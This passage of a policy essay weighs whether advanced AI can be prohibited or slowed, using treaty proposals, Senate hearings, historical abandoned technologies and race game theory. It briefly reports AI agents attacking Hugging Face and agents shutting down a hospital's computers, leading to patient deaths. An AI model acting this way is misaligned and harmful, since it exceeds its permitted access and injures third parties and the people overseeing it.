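Barnett objects that more people will die if AI is delayed. Aguirre replies, on the Keep The Future Human website, that tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI". He expects the AI industry to stay enormous as companies improve and specialise smaller systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would also preserve access to current, safe applications. Krueger's plan is harsher because companies also need advanced chips to run the models people already use.

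The exception implied by "almost" may be large. Lovely himself writes that AI now solves problems that stumped a "master of algorithms" and does year-long engineering projects in an hour. General models do this kind of work, and keeping them at roughly human level would mean giving some of it up.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how large the risk is and how much of it a delay would remove. Hinton recently told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. So a delay that removed the whole risk would be justified for up to thirteen years, even if we assume, unrealistically, that AI would otherwise have prevented every death from the first day. If the delay removed only a tenth of the risk, it would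 be justified for little more than one year. On Barnett's lower estimates, the justified delay would be much shorter. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whom many advocates of prohibition care about most.

A second objection is that agents are more useful than tools, so companies will build them whatever Aguirre recommends. Drago answers that tools can improve faster because they have more potential customers than systems that automate whole jobs, and more customers give developers more feedback. When he wrote in late 2025, he could also point out that agents were still unreliable and that tools produced more value, but that advantage has shrunk as agents have improved. If agents are more profitable, a preference for tools will not last in the market without laws to support it, so Aguirre's proposal is also a partial prohibition.

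Opponents also say that prohibition would give the lead to the least careful builder. Donald Trump, who calls fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", suggested that slowing American companies would help China. This is a strong objection to a ban in one country. The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify how many countries must take part, but under Krueger's plan, as Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* describes it, governments would enforce international limits, above all those of the United States and China.

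Yudkowsky and Soares answer more radically that being first is worth nothing if even a careful builder's superintelligence would kill everyone. Aguirre similarly argues that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to its makers. Neither reply will persuade an official who thinks a careful laboratory has a fair chance of keeping control, because she will still want that laboratory to be ahead. She might accept a limit that bound both sides if she could check that the other side was keeping to it.

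### Where the advocates disagree

They disagree first about how much to stop. The statement's signatories object to superintelligence, Krueger to any more powerful frontier model, and Aguirre to systems that combine his three properties. Drago would rather outcompete the dangerous systems than ban them. Others ask only for a slower pace. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition promoted by YouTube creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, while Amodei wants developers to pace their gains in capability. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed similar calls by world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 but said the urgency required practical solutions. Lovely's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* rejects even the idea of building a pause button, arguing that the project itself is objectionable.

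This reflects a disagreement about what is wrong with the project. Suppose researchers proved that a superintelligence would do exactly what its makers wanted, and the public approved. The statement's two conditions would probably be met, and its signatories would have no further ground for a prohibition. In Keep The Future Human's *The choice before us*, Aguirre likewise writes that humanity could decide to go further after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety. Lovely would still object, because obedient machines could put everyone out of work and enrich their owners. He considers solving the control problem neither necessary nor sufficient.

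The hardest conflict to settle is over who should have powerful computers. Aguirre and Krueger both take advantage of how few companies make advanced chips, because a government can watch a few factories and data centres. Drago sees that concentration as a danger, since whoever controls the computers could control the economy. He wants open-source models, computing that people control themselves, and ways to train models across many scattered machines. If he succeeded, inspectors enforcing a limit would have far more places to search.

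## The case that talk of inevitability shields the companies

The companies building transformative AI benefit when people believe that nobody can stop it. That belief gives investors a reason to fund it now and legislators a reason not to regulate it. Some critics therefore treat "inevitable" as a sales claim, and ask who gains from it as well as whether it is true.

### AGI as a trump card

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, made this argument at length in 2025. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Companies describe AGI as all-powerful but leave the details vague, so they can claim that it outweighs any definite harm. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's climate harm by saying that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change. By that reasoning, AGI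 has the best chance of solving the problem, so the world should build more data centres. Nobody can check whether the promised discovery will justify this year's emissions, because it has no stated date.

The institute thinks talk of a race has a similar effect on governments. If officials believe that another company will build AGI when one doesn't, they can treat the race as having its own momentum and neglect the AI that already affects their constituents. Nurses have demanded a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. The institute worries that if people believe AGI is about to transform all work, they will treat technologists as the authorities on nursing and teaching too.

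This case rested partly on doubts about the technology. The institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who held that AI can only remix what people have made. Later events have made the second doubt outdated and badly weakened the first. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. Alberto cites this in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as a sign that AI is advancing too quickly.

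The argument about choice still holds, because a government can refuse permission for a data centre whether or not the AI works, and the decision matters more if it does. But Schmidt's opponents have a harder task than they had in 2025. AI that solves famous problems might help with the climate, so they have to argue about its downsides as well as its promised benefits. Some critics never doubted the technology. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, takes the danger of superintelligence more seriously than Amodei does, and objects to Amodei's claim that others will go ahead regardless, which he sees as a commitment to racing.

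### What senators heard

If the claim that AI is inevitable protects companies, it should come up when legislators discuss regulating them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She recorded whom each witness represented and sorted the witnesses' and senators' statements into recurring themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values, and senators took up these ideas.

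William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the "genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can get the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman said OpenAI could either release AI in stages, so that people had time to adjust, or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. He did not mention the option of not building it. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability makes a legislator's job easier, because nobody has to write a law against something they think can't be stopped.

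She also notices that the industry called AI unstoppable while warning that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. A witness could reconcile the two claims by saying that AI is unstoppable worldwide but America's lead is fragile, and Dally did talk about preserving that lead. But he would then be arguing about which country gets there first, and could no longer call regulation futile.

The hearings are good evidence that executives and senators talked alike, but weaker evidence that the senators learned to talk this way from the executives. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Leach gives representative quotations instead of counts, so a reader can't tell how common each idea was. Blumenthal also still wanted rules. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to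 get a licence, and his remark about the gold rush sounds more like a complaint about missing law than a surrender. He seems to have ruled out a pause because of his belief in inevitability, but he remained willing to consider other limits.

### Two chief executives' essays

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely read two executives' essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about ten times as long), for what their wording includes, leaves out and takes for granted. He found the same four moves in both. Each executive distances himself from hype or prophecy but then makes prophecies of his own. He presents AI as the next stage of a history already under way. He admits that there are risks but leaves his forecast unchanged. Finally, he describes a future that only a company like his could deliver,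 while saying almost nothing about the company's revenue, investors or competitors.

Altman gives the clearest example of this talk of inevitability. He lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and then refers to "the path to the Intelligence Age", as if the outcome had been settled from the start. He sums up decades of competing research programmes and enormous investment in three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett points out that this phrase leaves out everyone who chose to fund that work.

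Amodei's essay fits less well. In the passage Barkett relies on, Amodei writes that humanity was "already headed" towards democracy and the rule of law, at least as a tendency, and that AI could get it there sooner. That claim is about politics and doesn't imply that anybody has to build AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* would have supported Barkett's point better, because in it Amodei writes that powerful AI was arguably inevitable once people had learned to control fire.

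Barkett argues that when two competitors with such different styles write the same kind of essay, the cause must be partly their companies' position. He allows that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity. Another explanation is that Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020, so the two men's ideas have a common history. Two essays are too few to separate these causes, and Barkett offers no evidence on whether readers believed either essay.

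### How the belief could make itself true

The belief that AGI is inevitable could matter even if nobody outside the industry shared it. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and states that expect AGI also expect a huge advantage for whoever gets it first, so they hurry. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

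Suppose two companies must each decide whether to wait a year before training a dangerous new model. Each values the outcome at 10 if both wait, 8 if it races alone, 4 if both race, and 0 if it waits while the other races. A company that thinks its rival will wait with probability *q* expects 10*q* from waiting and 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 4*q*, from racing, so waiting is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Both companies wait if each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will. If a year of speeches about inevitability lowers that to 50%, both race and each ends up with 4 instead of 10, even though the technology and their preferences haven't changed.

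If the 8 were a 12, each company would rather win alone than wait together. Both would then race whatever they believed about each other, and the speeches would make no difference. Fisher and Severini's argument therefore applies only to competitors who would prefer a shared delay. If Amodei and the rivals who endorsed his call for a slower pace in September 2026 meant what they said, they are competitors of this kind, and telling one another that nobody else will ever slow down does harm.

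### Motives and truth

A claim can be true even if it benefits the person who makes it. Alberto reports that after Amodei's call, Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and protect American dominance. Both responses support what Amodei had said in January about rivals carrying on, regardless of his commercial interest in saying it.

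Arguments from motive can also be used against opposite claims. In January Quartz remarked that Amodei had delivered his warning about an unstoppable race from "a podium built out of venture capital". When Amodei asked for a slower race in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. The Contrarian, a politics newsletter, suggested that a slowdown might give certain companies more time to raise profits before going public. The Business Times reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* that sceptics have sometimes dismissed executives' warnings about extinction as marketing. If Anthropic gains both by saying that nobody can slow AI and by saying that everyone must, its interests aren't evidence of which statement is right. Karpf's better argument, which doesn't depend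 on motives, is that technology follows money and regulation changes what makes money.

Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, asks why companies need to push AI on people if it is inevitable. Users struggle to turn it off in email and search engines, and AI featured heavily in that year's Super Bowl ads. Her question is a fair challenge to the idea that everyone will end up using AI products. But a company could fail to sell a chatbot to the public and still train a stronger model for its own researchers or for an army.

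The Contrarian's more serious complaint is that superintelligence serves as an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on responsibility until nobody has it. Its example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI called a warning shot for the world. The Contrarian saw a company with suspiciously lax security, and thought that the talk of rogue agents distracted people from asking why OpenAI had set them loose. Both descriptions can be accurate. A company that knows its agents may attack strangers' computers is more to blame if it fails to contain them, just as someone who owns an unpredictable dog has more reason to keep it on a lead.

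### "Somebody else would have"

Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known version of the personal excuse in May 2023, after leaving Google. He said he regretted his life's work but consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023).

Even if the technology would have existed without a particular company, that company can still be held accountable for how it built its own version. In the hospital case, patients died after a company's AI agents shut down the hospital's computers. A rival's plans for a similar system may show that hospitals were going to face such agents within the year, but they don't show that the rival would have let its agents reach the hospital's network or skipped the same test, as the company did.

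The excuse is harder to dismiss if the rival would have been just as careless and the same patients would have died, because the company can then truthfully say that its carelessness made no difference. But the rival could have said the same about the company. If the excuse works for one, it works for both, and nobody is responsible for deaths that the two companies could have prevented by taking care.

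### Two fires

Courts faced this problem long before AI. They usually decide whether a defendant caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened without the defendant's act. That test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to do the harm. In a Wisconsin case, sparks from a railway's locomotive started a fire that merged with another, of unknown origin, before reaching a man's property. The combined fire destroyed the property, as either fire would have done alone.

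Writing for the state's supreme court in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co*, Owen (1927) held the railway liable for the entire loss. If each of two wrongdoers could plead the other's wrong as a defence, he reasoned, both would escape and the innocent owner would bear the cost. In a similar case in 1898, the court had found a railway not liable because nobody had identified the origin of the second fire. Owen declined to do the same, since the owner had proved who started one fire and traced it to his property. The railway now had to prove anything that might excuse it.

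Owen left room for two defences. A railway might escape liability if the other fire had a natural cause, such as lightning, or if it was so much bigger that it swallowed up the railway's own fire, as a forest fire might.

The lightning defence helps explain why it matters when people describe AI as a force of nature, as the founders of Mechanize do with their image of a stream. A careless developer might have a defence if a rival's AI arrived like lightning, but people run the rival companies, and courts can judge them too. The forest-fire defence might suit a small start-up, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which are too closely matched for any of them to say that another had swallowed it up. A developer is also usually worse placed than the railway, which could at least point to a second fire that was burning, while the developer is pointing to one that a rival might have lit later.

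Owen's rule, however, applies only to wrongdoers. It stops a careless company from using another company's carelessness as an excuse, but it doesn't establish that building powerful AI is itself wrong. Someone who thinks a careful developer does nothing wrong could accept the whole judgment.

Unlike Hinton's excuse, Amodei's main defence of Anthropic depends on the company making a difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that staying out of AI development would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He says Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed, so that its rivals compete on safety. Anthropic therefore can't also plead that everything would have turned out the same without it. It would have to show that it is more careful than whoever would have taken its place, and that its entry didn't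 simply make the others go faster. On the first point, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe.

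## What the history of abandoned technologies shows

Hinton's excuse and Amodei's defence of Anthropic both depend on the assumption that if one builder had stayed out, another would have gone ahead. History can partly test this. The assumption is probably safe if people have never turned down a technology that they could build and badly wanted. If they have often done so, anyone who makes the assumption about AI has to explain why AI is different.

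### A list of 160 candidates

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has searched broadly for cases in which technologies were delayed or given up, and he described the search in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). His public spreadsheet lists about 160 candidates. In comments on LessWrong, Maas explains that he sorts them by whether the technology simply came late, its potential makers held back from it, or they developed it and then abandoned it. He also sorts them by whether one party decided alone, several agreed, or outsiders imposed the decision. He rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to AGI, but he calls these ratings subjective and warns that many of the cases need much more analysis.

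Inventions can be delayed for centuries or longer. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. These cases count against the idea that inventions arrive as soon as they become possible, but nobody in either case considered the technology and rejected it.

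Other cases on the list do involve a decision. Edward Teller, who helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Maas concludes that states' record of restraint is imperfect, but better than their interests would suggest and often better than people expected at the time. He thinks this should make people less pessimistic about restraining AI, but not optimistic.

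Two of his examples now support the other side. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, but the Americans built their own, which grew into the internet. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dropped a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", and companies have since built machines that solve famous problems in mathematics. In each case one institution stopped and the technology arrived anyway, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. Many entries on such a list are abandoned projects, which are much more common than abandoned technologies.

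### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applies a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that somebody could have expected to gain a lot from but passed up because they would harm others. That rules out projects that people dropped because they were expensive or didn't work. Only three cases have been fully investigated. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the rest, including various weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, as merely plausible.

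One of the three is geoengineering, specifically spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country would gain at least tens of billions a year, so it could pay the full cost alone and still benefit, but none has done so. Most climate scientists oppose the research, environmental groups campaign against particular experiments, and without experiments nobody can show that the method is safe.

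The other two are nuclear power, which several countries have restricted at a cost of billions of dollars a year, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers didn't run any for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials. Ethics boards are blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit if a vaccine comes early, so they are inclined to refuse these trials.

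The group's main doubt is about who would have collected the gains. Earlier vaccines would have saved thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned much more. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no electricity company can charge for. AI companies expect to keep a good part of what their systems earn, so they face a stronger temptation than most of the people in these cases.

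### Five cases

| Case | Attraction | Who stopped it, and how | How long | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Security against stronger enemies | Governments, by treaty, inspection, alliances and American pressure | Treaty open since 1968 | Nine nuclear states with about 12,000 warheads |
| Biological weapons | Mass killing at low cost | The United States alone in 1969, then a treaty | Treaty in force since 1975 | A huge secret Soviet programme |
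| Human reproductive cloning | Genetically related children, scientific fame | Legislatures, funders and the medical profession | Since 1997 | Unproven claims, no confirmed birth |
| Supersonic passenger aircraft | Half the flying time | The US Congress, aviation regulators, and airlines that would not buy | No service since 2003 | Concorde, for 27 years |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Scientific curiosity, possible drug manufacture | Scientists, then public funders | Since 2024 | Nothing known |

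**Nuclear weapons.** In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. By Maas's count, governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, nearly every other country has promised not to build nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check its reactors. The United States also protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they explored building a bomb.

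These measures limited how many countries have nuclear weapons but did not prevent the weapons from existing. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers on AI policy mostly treat the plan's failure as a warning.

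Countries can also leave treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined eight treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied country may withdraw. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia has since invaded it twice. Other governments will have noticed this, although Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it.

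Richard Nixon renounced America's biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The United States gave up little, since it could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and cheap germ weapons would mostly have helped poorer countries threaten it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and possession, took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

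The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, which made cheating easy. It probably helped make biological weapons disreputable, and no country now admits to having any. But the Soviet Union broke the treaty on an enormous scale for nearly twenty years, which is a serious problem for anyone who cites it as a model for AI. The United States suffered no military defeat as a result, mainly because neither side used the weapons.

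**Human cloning.** In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned human embryo in a woman, and dozens of other countries have banned human cloning. The United States still has no federal law against it. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never provided proof.

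Human cloning was dangerous, which makes it harder to tell how much laws and norms held it back. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a doctor who got similar results with women would have faced prison or ruin even without a special law. But the technique has improved. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, and breeders pay for cloned polo ponies. Still, nobody has announced a credible attempt to clone a person, even in countries where it might be legal. The nearest breach of the norm was by a single scientist using a different technology, gene editing. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. A court sent him to prison for three years, and other scientists did not rush to follow him.

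Concorde, a supersonic airliner, carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. It also made a sonic boom wherever it flew faster than sound. In 1964 the US aviation agency tested public tolerance by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the agency banned civil supersonic flight over land. Most airlines that had reserved Concordes cancelled. British and French taxpayers had paid to develop the plane, and only British Airways and Air France flew it, from 1976 to 2003. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for about seven months.

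Several countries restricted supersonic passenger flight without a treaty, but their restraint has not proved permanent. In June 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift its ban on supersonic flights over land, and at least one American company is trying to build a new supersonic airliner.

**Mirror-image bacteria.** Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria depend on the shape of molecules, so they might do little to stop it. In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned about this in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had hoped to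 make such organisms but changed their minds when they examined the danger.

Institutions have responded quickly. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a global moratorium and that the United States barred federal funding for work to create mirror organisms in July 2026. No binding worldwide ban exists, and many of the limits do not apply to privately funded laboratories. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no group known to be trying to create a mirror organism, though the EU, the United States and China had all funded projects, some as recently as 2019.

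Restraint has been easy so far because experts think a mirror organism is still ten to thirty years away. It will become harder as useful research brings scientists closer to making one. Mirror-image molecules break down slowly in the body and can make good drugs, and other biologists are learning to assemble ordinary cells from scratch. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that some scientists may still try to create mirror life, because they doubt the danger or think they can control it. The paper recommends that the United States promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of making it.

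### Did people only give up what they could replace?

Barnett and colleagues, in their essay for Mechanize, argue that a technology is easy to refuse when a substitute exists. The five cases mostly support this. Ordinary jets could take Concorde's passengers to the same places, a few hours slower. Infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm instead of cloning. The United States still had nuclear weapons when Nixon gave up biological ones. Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without mirror bacteria, and an American promise of protection gave West Germany much of the security that its own bomb would have.

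South Africa had no such protector, but it needed its bombs less by the time it dismantled them, because Soviet-backed forces were leaving the region and the white government was preparing to give up power. Challenge trials are a stronger counterexample to the objection, because the substitute was a slower trial during a pandemic, and people died during the delay.

If a slower trial counts as a substitute, though, almost anything does, and the objection can explain every refusal after the fact. A fairer test would be how much of the benefit the alternative offered. By that measure, Concorde was easy to give up and challenge trials were fairly hard to give up.

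The prospect of regulation can also increase the supply of substitutes, which the objection treats as fixed. In the early 1980s, chemical companies had largely set aside their search for replacements for CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. They resumed it in earnest when governments moved towards limits, and the replacements made a worldwide phase-out much cheaper. This precedent is encouraging for Aguirre and Drago, who want better tools to replace autonomous agents. Substitution would work less well if, as Barnett and colleagues believe, customers want a machine that needs no worker at all.

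### Restraint or a bad product?

Some apparent refusals may only show that a technology was poor. Maas includes the early electric car among his delays. It sold about as well as the petrol car in America in the 1900s, and he attributes its decline to culture. Buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring.

Poor batteries are a simpler explanation for the electric car's decline. An electric car of the period was heavy, went a few dozen miles and then needed hours to recharge. By 1912 a petrol car could cost less than half as much, and the electric starter was about to replace the hand crank, one of the petrol car's worst features. The wish to go touring may have been cultural, but only the petrol car could satisfy it. More investment might have produced better batteries sooner, though the large improvements came only with lithium-ion cells in the 1990s. The electric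 car's decline is therefore weak evidence that people can decline a technology that works.

A technology's high cost can itself be partly a result of restrictions on it. Nuclear power stations were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970. Then opposition and stricter rules meant that companies built fewer of them, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply. AI Impacts thinks this is partly why they still struggle to compete. Concorde may have suffered in a similar way. The United States banned supersonic flight over its land, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and a manufacturer that sells fewer aircraft has to charge more for each.

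Reactor designs improve when companies build reactors, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Keeping models from the public would therefore slow AI development less than a ban on new power stations slowed nuclear engineering.

### What the records leave out

Historians also see an unrepresentative sample. In *No True Scotland*, an essay from May 2026, Maas calls this the "wooden stupa effect", a phrase borrowed from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century the Kushans, who ruled around modern Peshawar, built wooden towers between 400 and 700 feet tall, larger than almost anything in Rome. Lightning repeatedly burned them down. If towers that size can be almost forgotten, a plan that was never carried out has little chance of being remembered. Maas infers that people underestimate how often their predecessors held back from developing a technology.

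He also argues against dismissing evidence from pre-industrial societies. If determinists exclude every case that doesn't fit as not "truly" technological, their theory becomes impossible to refute. That is fair, but on Dafoe's theory, societies without strong rivals nearby are a poor guide to what China and the United States will do.

The sample is also biased in the other direction. Maas looked for cases of restraint, so his list can show that restraint happens but not how often. To estimate that, he would also need the cases in which people tried to stop a technology and failed. Secrecy can also make failures look like successes. A historian writing in 1985 could easily have counted biological weapons as a success, because the Soviet programme was still hidden. An unknown number of today's apparent successes may hide similar programmes.

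### Where AI fits

Like nuclear weapons, the most capable AI systems need expensive, specialised equipment from a few suppliers. As with mirror life, leading scientists in the field have publicly warned against going further, and the danger from AI would extend to whoever built it. In 2022 Maas thought public aversion, which had helped in earlier cases, was absent or weak for AI. It seems stronger now, judging by the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence.

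AI differs from the technologies that were abandoned mainly in how much money it earns during development. Maas found that countries and companies gave up a technology more easily when its reward was distant and uncertain, with nothing to sell in the meantime, and when a single institution controlled it. AI developers sell each model while they train its successor, and several of them compete. A reader replying to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on LessWrong, pointed out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later, whereas the rewards of nuclear power are harder to realise. Companies therefore have more to lose immediately when officials restrict AI.

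The possible gains are also larger than in any of the five cases. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu, two of Mechanize's founders, looked for precedents for a technology that raises output tenfold. The closest they found were early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. They found no convincing evidence that anyone could have done more than delay either, and Britain had tried and failed to keep its machines at home. These are only two examples, though, and Britain was trying to keep an advantage for itself, which gave every other country a reason to break the rule. An agreement that also bound the countries that wrote it would give rivals less reason to cheat, though still some.

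Whether these precedents apply also depends on which kind of AI someone wants to stop. More than a billion people already use AI, and Research Communities by Springer Nature's *AI is already here* (2026) observes that societies rarely settle the terms of a technology's use before it has become part of daily life. It is too late to prevent chatbots, but nobody yet sells superintelligence, and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which governments agreed before any army had used such weapons widely. Armies gave up little by accepting it because they had other ways to disable an enemy.

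How much leakage people can tolerate also matters. If two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, a rule that prevents most of them removes most of the danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a rule that stopped all but nine countries from building it would be a complete failure. Someone who mainly fears that AI agents will put millions out of work could consider the same result a considerable success.

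A decisive precedent for prohibition would be a case in which rival powers gave up a technology because it was dangerous, although they knew it worked and had nothing else nearly as good. They would also have to go without it for generations and open their laboratories widely enough to rule out another secret Soviet programme. None of the five cases comes close to meeting all these conditions. Nuclear weapons were valuable enough to be a fair test, but nine countries have them. No breach has been confirmed in the case of cloning, which offers no government a quick advantage.

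Mirror life could still become a much better test. Scientists once argued for making mirror bacteria partly because they could manufacture mirror-image drugs cheaply. If that turned out to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and every country still refused to make them for fifty years, determinists would struggle to explain it. A failure to prevent mirror bacteria would be just as informative, because almost every expert opposes making them, hardly anyone stands to profit, and the work is at least several years from completion. If somebody makes them anyway, it will be hard to believe that governments can prevent superintelligence, which many powerful people want.

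## Whether rival companies and states would hold back

Nuclear weapons are the hardest precedent for anyone who hopes to restrain AI, because rivals that feared each other built them. Many people in the AI industry think they are in a similar position. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

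Competition probably pushes companies and states to keep developing AI, but how strongly depends on how dangerous each developer thinks the race is. A developer that thinks the race is dangerous enough has a selfish reason to hold back, as long as its rivals do too.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two equally matched developers must each choose whether to race or pace. The numbers here are only illustrative. Whoever builds transformative AI first gains 100, and the other gains nothing. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both lose 100. If both pace, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain 50.

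A developer that races against a pacing rival is certain to win unless there is a disaster. It expects 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*, which is more than 50 only if *p* is below 0.25. The pacing rival gains nothing if there is no disaster and loses 100 if there is one. If both race and avoid a disaster, each again has an even chance of the prize, so each expects 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 50 − 150*p*.

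| Choices | What the developer expects | If *p* is 10% | If *p* is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, its rival paces | 100 − 200*p* | 80 | 20 |
| Both race | 50 − 150*p* | 35 | −10 |
| It paces, its rival races | −100*p* | −10 | −40 |

At 10%, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 35 each, although each would get 50 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace isn't credible here, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

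At a 40% risk of disaster, there are two stable outcomes. If both developers are pacing, either one would cut its result from 50 to 20 by starting to race. If both are racing, either one would cut its result from −10 to −40 by stopping alone. Racing is the better response to a racing rival in this game unless disaster is certain. Which outcome they reach therefore depends on trust. At a 40% risk, a developer should pace if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. At 30%, it needs to be about 78% sure.

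The two developers also have to agree roughly on the danger. If one estimates the risk at 10% and the other at 40%, the first will race regardless, and the second will race too once it realises this. A developer may therefore need to persuade its rival that the risk is real, which can matter as much as persuading it that the developer will keep its word.

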